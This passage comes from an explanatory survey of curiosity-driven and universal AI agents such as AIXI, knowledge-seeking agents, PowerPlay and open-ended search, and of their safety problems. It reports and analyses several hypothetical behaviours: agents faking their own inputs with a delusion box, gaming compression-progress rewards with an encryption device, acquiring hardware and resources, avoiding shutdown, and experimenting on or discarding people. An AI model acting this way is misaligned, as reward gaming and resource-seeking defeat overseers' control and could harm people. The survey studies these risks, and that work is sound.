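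The guarantee also depends on the initial weights. If these are badly chosen, AIXI can stick to almost any policy because it expects zero reward forever if it deviates. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, but describes convergence guarantees for such general agents as difficult to prove.

AIXI's theorem guarantees nothing for an agent with limited computation, because it doesn't establish how close an approximation will come to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the existing approximation algorithms impractical, but takes them as a sign that more computation and data can in principle bring an agent closer to AIXI.

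Schmidhuber's second ideal, the Gödel machine, takes into account the resources that computation uses. It starts with an ordinary learning program and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and the reward it should maximize, which can include compression progress. The machine spends part of its time searching for proofs. It rewrites its code only when it has proved that switching now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The proof therefore has to account for better rewrites the machine might find later, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal.

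This guarantee holds for a limited machine, but it is narrow. A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, and some useful changes may have no proof. The theorem also sets no practical limit on how long the first useful proof will take, and until then the machine runs its initial program, even if that program is bad.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

AIXI needs someone to provide its reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by seeking observations that it considers improbable.

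In a deterministic world, this kind of surprise has to run out, because the agent can never rule out the program that produces its observations. If the agent initially gives that program a probability of 2⁻³⁰, it can collect at most 30 bits of surprise. Until the surprise runs out, any plan that might still surprise the agent is worth trying, and unlike the agent with two buttons, it has no other reward to pursue. Orseau proves that the agent becomes optimal at this task in the long run, for certain ways of weighting the future.

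When an environment is random, a surprising observation does not necessarily add knowledge. The table compares how unpredictable an observation is with how much it is expected to reveal about the world.

| What the agent can do | Unpredictability | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Open a box that holds either a red or a blue ball | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Toss a coin that is either fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
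| Toss a coin that is known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that maximizes unpredictability values the fair coin as much as the box, and more than the coin it knows less about. After opening the box, it will keep tossing the fair coin, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore replace surprise with expected information gain. In the table, the new agent would open the box, test the doubtful coin and ignore the fair one. They show that the agent doesn't mistake noise for information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, because it keeps testing where its hypotheses still differ.

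The agent also avoids traps it can't escape. In a sealed, empty cell, for example, it would lose the chance to learn anything more about the world outside. But it can only avoid traps it has some reason to expect.

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and that the agent can update the probabilities of all of them. A neural network usually represents only one or a few hypotheses at a time, and all of them may be wrong. The theorems therefore don't apply to practical rewards that only estimate information gain, even when the formula looks the same.

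### Faking the evidence

An agent could also get reward by changing what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that lets the agent replace its inputs with the output of any program it chooses.

A reward-maximizing agent would set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box, it will start to use it at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds

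1 / (2 − r̄).

For an average reward of 0.5, that is two-thirds. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would show itself a fake success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict, and so would no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box all the time. The agent wrote the program in the box, so the box's output can't help it tell one environment with a box from another, and it has to observe the world outside to do that.

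They call these results statements, not theorems, and support them with arguments. For the knowledge-seeking agent, the argument covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also assume that the agent can work out what its own program will display. The agent in the paper seeks improbable observations, as Orseau's 2011 agent does. A real agent with a simple statistical predictor could have the box display the digits of π, which it could not predict, and so keep surprising itself.

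A reward-maximizing agent that can prove theorems about itself could still cheat. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use the box too, since faking the reward may provably increase the reward it receives.

### When exploration becomes fatal

AIXI can miss a better option by exploring too little, so researchers looked for agents that explore enough to do well in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero with probability 1:

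V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0.

Here h_t is the agent's history up to step t, V^π is the value of its own policy, and V* is the value of the best policy from that point on. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as possible in the pit. The weak version requires only that the gap between the two values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

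*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the strong requirement, as long as it doesn't look too far into the future. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to go on it. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less often.

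Cohen and colleagues prove that such agents come to serious harm in dangerous environments. The first part of their proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it goes through a dark doorway ten times and never again, although it keeps passing it. Some computable environment is identical to the real one except that it gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh visit. The agent has no evidence that it isn't in that environment. If it were, it would miss that reward forever, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of visits.

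In the second part of the proof, an agent that keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it will take infinitely many of them. Its chance of surviving a thousand is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and this approaches zero as the number grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call that being incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way left to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents.

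The proof assumes that the real environment won't offer close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent receiving that much reward would have no reason to explore further. Inq and the two other main agents of this type try everything even without this assumption.

The theorem's main condition is that an agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Real systems don't meet it, because their designers build in assumptions about the world and most systems eventually stop exploring. So the theorem doesn't imply that practical curious agents will destroy themselves. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it. Anyone who refuses that experiment gives up asymptotic optimality. The theorem does imply that a better universal explorer can't solve the problem of safe exploration, and it makes AIXI's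 decision to stop exploring look more sensible.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. In a small simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Like AIXI, the ideal version considers all computable environments, so no real system can run it. Its safety also depends on a mentor who avoids disaster, because the theorem guarantees only reward.

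### Costs and limited resources

More recent work adds constraints that the older theorems left out. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that weighs information against cost. It chooses the experiment with the highest value of

β × expected information gain − expected cost,

where β measures how curious the agent is. They prove that the agent's beliefs approach the truth if three conditions hold:

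- Its initial uncertainty, H₀, is finite.
- Wrong hypotheses predict higher costs than the true one, by an average of at least A.
- β is large enough that, for at least one available experiment, the information is worth its cost.

To reduce the expected probability of all wrong hypotheses combined to ε, it is enough to run

T ≥ βH₀ / (Aε)

experiments, where β is the highest value used. With β = 2, H₀ = 3, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 120. Under similar conditions, they also limit the total cost of the agent's mistakes.

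The second condition excludes a purely curious agent. If experiments have no cost, A is zero and the formula gives no finite number. The third condition can become harder to meet as the agent learns. If an experiment costs 0.1 and brings 0.05 units of information, β must be at least 2. If the same experiment later brings only 0.001 units, β must be at least 100, unless the cost has fallen too. Li and colleagues advise increasing β when little information is available, but elsewhere they recommend lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. The theorem also assumes that the agent can calculate information gain exactly, which large neural networks can't do.

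The older theory also assumes that the agent stands outside its environment. A real agent is a program on a computer in the world it studies, and other agents may be predicting what it will do. AIXI can't represent such a world correctly, because it considers only computable environments and a world that contains AIXI isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory in which the agent's hypotheses cover its own behavior along with everything else. The theory leaves out the possibility of the agent or its environment changing the agent's policy, which was part of Ring and Orseau's concern.

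There is still no comparable theory of learning progress with limited resources. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes studying agents that are rewarded for learning progress and must divide their resources among observing, acting and thinking. It is a position paper with a plan for experiments, so it has no result yet on what such agents would converge to.

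## What a curious agent would want

Csaky argues that an agent rewarded for learning progress will also want better sensors, more ways to act, more memory and more computing power. Other researchers have asked whether such an agent would value people, and whether it might find an easy substitute for learning about the world. Most of these arguments are theoretical.

### More hardware, more learning

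Schmidhuber ends the PowerPlay paper by advising against letting a general version loose on a network of computers, possibly with control over physical devices and the ability to acquire more resources. Unlike a traditional virus, it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. He compares its drive to extend its abilities with the way many people seek more power once their basic needs are met, and says this drive may sometimes conflict with human intentions and could also harm the system itself.

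PowerPlay's rules show how a curious agent could come to want more hardware. Each task normally limits the number of computing steps, but Schmidhuber says the limit should be in physical clock time if programs can acquire extra processors. PowerPlay also counts a faster solution to an old task as progress. Suppose the solver takes 10 seconds for a task, and a second processor would cut that to 6. A program that rents the processor would pass the test just as a better algorithm would. If renting takes a 30-bit program and the better algorithm takes a 60-bit one with the same running time, the search reaches the rental program about a billion (2³⁰) times sooner.

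Csaky's agent weighs such purchases against their cost. It maximizes

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) (r_t − costs_t)],

where r_t is learning progress, γ is the discount factor, and the costs cover observing, acting, computing and storing memories. For this agent to seek more resources, four things have to hold:

1. A shortage of something, such as memory or sensors, is holding back its learning.
2. The agent can do something about the shortage.
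3. The extra learning is worth more than it costs.
4. The agent can foresee this or discover it by trial and error, even if the benefit comes much later.

Suppose installing a second camera uses up 50 units of an agent's reward, and the camera then adds 0.1 units per step, net of upkeep. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future benefit is worth at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the agent wouldn't install the camera. A more patient agent, with a factor of 0.999, would install it, because the benefit could be worth up to 100. But if the camera can provide only 30 units of reward from learning in total, installing it is never worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

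The pressure should therefore fade once the agent has learned nearly all of a small world. Csaky suggests that an agent aware of its limits may be most curious about what would happen without them, because that future is harder to predict. This reasoning substitutes surprise for learning progress. The agent would value an unpredictable future only if it expected to get better at predicting that future.

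No experiment by Schmidhuber's group or Csaky has shown the effect. The 2012 PowerPlay experiments ran a fixed-size network on an ordinary PC, and the network had no way to obtain more hardware. Csaky plans to start with grid worlds in which observations are blurred or delayed, and expects an agent to spend resources on better sensors or actions only when this increases its long-term reward. The quality of its connection to the world should then rise and level off. The hypothesis would fail if the agent never spent resources this way despite clear gains, or if it always spent too much, no matter how much the improvements required. Overspending would be a more serious problem for people who need the same resources than for the theory.

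The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources, get more computing power and avoid being shut off. The agent would do these things only as means to its goal, so a curious agent should lose interest in hardware that doesn't help it learn. Yudkowsky also assumes an agent that is good at predicting which actions serve its goal, which current curiosity algorithms are not.

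Learning doesn't always require staying intelligent, either. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) imagine a trusted scientist who offers an agent whatever it wants most if it agrees to become as intelligent as a stone. They argue that their knowledge-seeking agent would accept if accepting led to highly complex observations and refusing led only to simple ones. The agent judges the offer by how many possible worlds the observations would rule out, even though it could no longer do anything with them.

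In their companion paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent then has a reason to protect itself, because a damaged agent may stop choosing informative actions. But it gains nothing from staying intact in a world that never surprises it, whereas a reward-seeking agent that uses the box only has to survive.

### Would it want people around?

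Schmidhuber has argued in talks and interviews that curious AIs would take an interest in life and in humans. Elon Musk has argued similarly for xAI, the AI company he founded. To conclude that people would be safe, one has to assume that they offer such an AI a lot to learn and will continue to, that the AI needs them alive to learn it, and that keeping them alive means treating them well.

People would plausibly interest a curious agent at first. Human societies are complicated, and much of what people do follows patterns that a learner could discover. But what interests a learner depends on its abilities. Csaky points out that a person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. Similarly, an AI's interests may move on from people as its abilities grow.

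In Schmidhuber's own theory, interest ends. *Driven by Compression Progress* calls data "temporarily interesting" because the reward comes from learning to compress it better. Suppose studying humans brings an AI 1,000 units of progress in the first year, and the amount halves each year after that. If the AI could gain 10 units a year by using the same land and electricity for something else, that would be the better use from the eighth year on, when studying humans would bring only 7.8 units.

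People also keep producing new things, such as music, theories and institutions, so an AI's learning progress from studying them need not fall to zero. An AI that expected this to continue would have a reason to keep people around. The strength of that reason would depend on how much it could learn from other sources of patterns in the universe instead.

The AI might not need living people for much of this learning. In Schmidhuber's theory, the agent stores its entire history and can make progress on old data at any time. The AI could store books, genomes and brain scans and study those. But records don't contain the answer to every question someone might later ask. An agent that doesn't know what it will want to find out has a good reason not to destroy something it cannot recreate, just as the ideal knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps that would end its learning. This is the best argument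 for Schmidhuber's and Musk's view.

Curiosity may still support keeping only a sample of people. The error in estimating an average shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so sampling 10,000 people gives an error of about 1%, and sampling eight billion reduces it to about 0.001%. Some questions, such as how large societies work, need large societies, but curiosity alone is not enough to justify the resources needed to answer all of them.

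Being interesting does not guarantee good treatment. Biologists find fruit flies interesting, so they breed them, give them harmful mutations and dissect them. Experiments often reveal more than observation does, and a reward for learning does not include what the subject wants. People who study other people usually have motives besides curiosity, including sympathy, and they follow rules that limit what they may do, but a purely curious agent by definition has neither.

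*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) explains why an AI can harm a value that its goal leaves out. The chess computer Deep Blue's goal didn't include the number of pieces on black squares, but its moves kept changing that number. Similarly, an AI that valued only life and happiness might rewire people's brains so that they could be happy without freedom. An AI that valued only interesting people could have reasons to make them more interesting, whether or not they liked it.

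### The encryption machine

Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), the talk's title presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humor. Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber also proposed it as the right goal for an advanced AI. In the question period, Yudkowsky objected that science and art were not the best ways to achieve that goal, because the agent could make more compression progress with a device that encrypts a simple sequence of bits and later reveals the key.

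Suppose the device picks a random 128-bit key, uses it to turn a million 1s into a sequence that looks random, and then displays the key. Without the key, the agent has to store the sequence bit by bit. With the key, it can store a rule that regenerates the whole sequence. If the program for the cipher takes 2,000 bits, the first run earns

(1,000,000 + 128) − (2,000 + 128) = 998,000 bits.

The key appears on both sides because the agent has to store it either way. In the next run, the device uses a new key. The agent already has the cipher program, so it earns the full million bits. By comparison, each new red box in the earlier example earned 900 bits.

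No source of observations can do much better than the device. If the agent can always store an observation bit by bit, its total reward cannot exceed the number of bits it has received plus any it can save on its initial model. The table shows how close the device comes to this limit once the agent knows the cipher, ignoring the few bits needed to mark where each sequence starts and ends.

| Encrypted bits | Bits received, including the key | Bits stored afterward | Reward as a share of bits received |
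|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 1,408 | 128 | 91% |
| 12,800 | 12,928 | 128 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,128 | 128 | 99.99% |

Even an impatient agent could use the device, because the shortest sequence in the table and its key arrive in 14 milliseconds at 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's rough figure for human senses. Scientific discoveries reward the agent less steadily, because once it knows the law of gravity, it can encode new observations of falling objects in few bits as soon as they arrive.

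The trick works only on learners with limited computing power, because a learner with unlimited power could try every key and work out the pattern before the device revealed it. A machine testing 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸. Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, so the trick is still a problem for it.

A better reply is to change how the agent measures progress. The calculation above assumes a world model that predicts each bit from earlier ones. Such a model cannot use a key that arrives later, so it has to store each new key, which counts as an improvement every time. A different compressor could read the whole history before encoding it. After the first run, it would include the general rule that a displayed key unlocks the preceding sequence. When the next key arrived, the old model could already compress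 the new sequence, so the old and new models would do equally well on the same history and the reward would be zero. The first run would still earn 998,000 bits.

Other rewards defend against the device in different ways. If the cipher is known, an ideal agent that seeks information about the device can learn at most 128 bits from each key, however long the sequence. With Mittal and Gupta's sealed test, the agent would get no reward unless the device helped it with the test data, but that reward has a fixed end point. A designer could also refuse to reward the agent for keys that someone else reveals. It would be hard to do this without also refusing to reward it for learning from a teacher who explains Newton's laws, because the teacher also reveals a short rule behind a lot of confusing data.

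Yudkowsky's account of the exchange includes no answer from Schmidhuber. The objection is weaker against the theory as an explanation of human curiosity, because people can't run a modern cipher in their heads and so wouldn't make the compression progress. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use compression progress as the only goal of a powerful AI. Yudkowsky's broader point is that designers think of attractive ways to satisfy a formula, such as science, while a strong search may find a way they never considered that satisfies it better, and may find another after each correction.

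### Steering open-ended systems

Clune's approach has no single formula for an agent to exploit, but it also gives designers less direct control. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the agents it produces pursue. In ordinary training, the designer tries to reward the desired result directly, whereas in open-ended search the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce that result.

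Their main example is biological evolution, which rewards survival and reproduction and produced intelligent beings who pursue food, sex and many other things. These desires served reproduction more reliably in the past. People now use birth control, and in rich countries more die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

Ecoffet and colleagues see a benefit in the gap between what evolution rewarded and what people pursue. Because people can question their inherited drives, they can pursue justice, friendship and art, much of which a society devoted to maximum reproduction would eliminate as inefficient. Open-ended search might therefore produce better agents if they can outgrow what the search rewarded. Many safety researchers try to prevent this divergence. The human example offers them limited reassurance, because humans are judging the outcome by human values. If AI systems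 outgrew the goals people gave them, human goals would be the ones set aside, as maximizing reproduction was for humans.

Whether such agents would respect humans may depend partly on whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if they do, search is more likely to produce agents that discover them through reasoning. But an agent could learn what is right, get its reward for learning it, and then do something else. Ecoffet and colleagues also think a highly capable agent can probably pursue almost any goal, even one it knows is pointless.

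The history of breeding gives some reason for optimism about control. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals within 30 generations. But interventions in ecosystems have often gone wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Breeders could make corrections in every generation, which is much harder once the animals have spread into the wild.

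Ecoffet and colleagues propose several experiments to find out how controllable open-ended search is:

- Run a search for a while, then continue it in several copies with different random choices, and measure how far the results diverge.
- Train a controller that receives an exact goal and sets the rewards of an open-ended search to reach it.
- Let people, or models trained on their preferences, choose which agents to develop further.
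- Change the physics in POET's simulator to test whether its walkers can cope with a world that differs from their training.
- Develop automatic ways to explain how an agent works, since a search may invent designs that no existing method can analyze.

They also suggest a test of "selective discovery", in which a program must find many new behaviors without ever trying a catastrophic one. In a simple version, a robot must discover as many ways of moving as possible without once crashing into a wall. This is difficult because a filter has to recognize danger in behaviors that nobody has seen before. Suppose a search produces a million candidates, 1% of them are dangerous, and the filter catches 99.9% of those. The program would still try 10 dangerous behaviors. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not if one of them could cause a disaster. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about exploration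 and destruction points to the same difficulty for agents that try everything.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, and later work has tested only parts of their agenda. In Clune's later systems, *OMNI*'s filter for interesting tasks influences which tasks survive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed tests influence which agents survive. Neither ensures that everything the search tries is harmless.

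*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance which works early on may stop working as a system changes, so people have to keep updating it. The paper treats alignment in such systems as a separate problem because their values can change over time and emerge from interactions among agents, models, tools and environments. It also says open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective. That is true of POET's collection of agents as a whole, but each walker maximizes an ordinary reward. Schmidhuber's curious agent has a fixed formula for its whole life, and the difficulty is that this formula favors different activities as the agent learns.

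Designers could give an agent an external reward for helping people as well as an intrinsic reward for learning. If the agent adds the two, the balance depends on their scale. If it expected a million bits of compression progress from harming someone, a penalty of 1,000 would not deter it. Capping the intrinsic reward would help only if the penalty exceeded everything the agent could still gain under the cap. Amayuelas and colleagues consider it an open problem how to weigh the two kinds of reward in agents that act through language and software tools.
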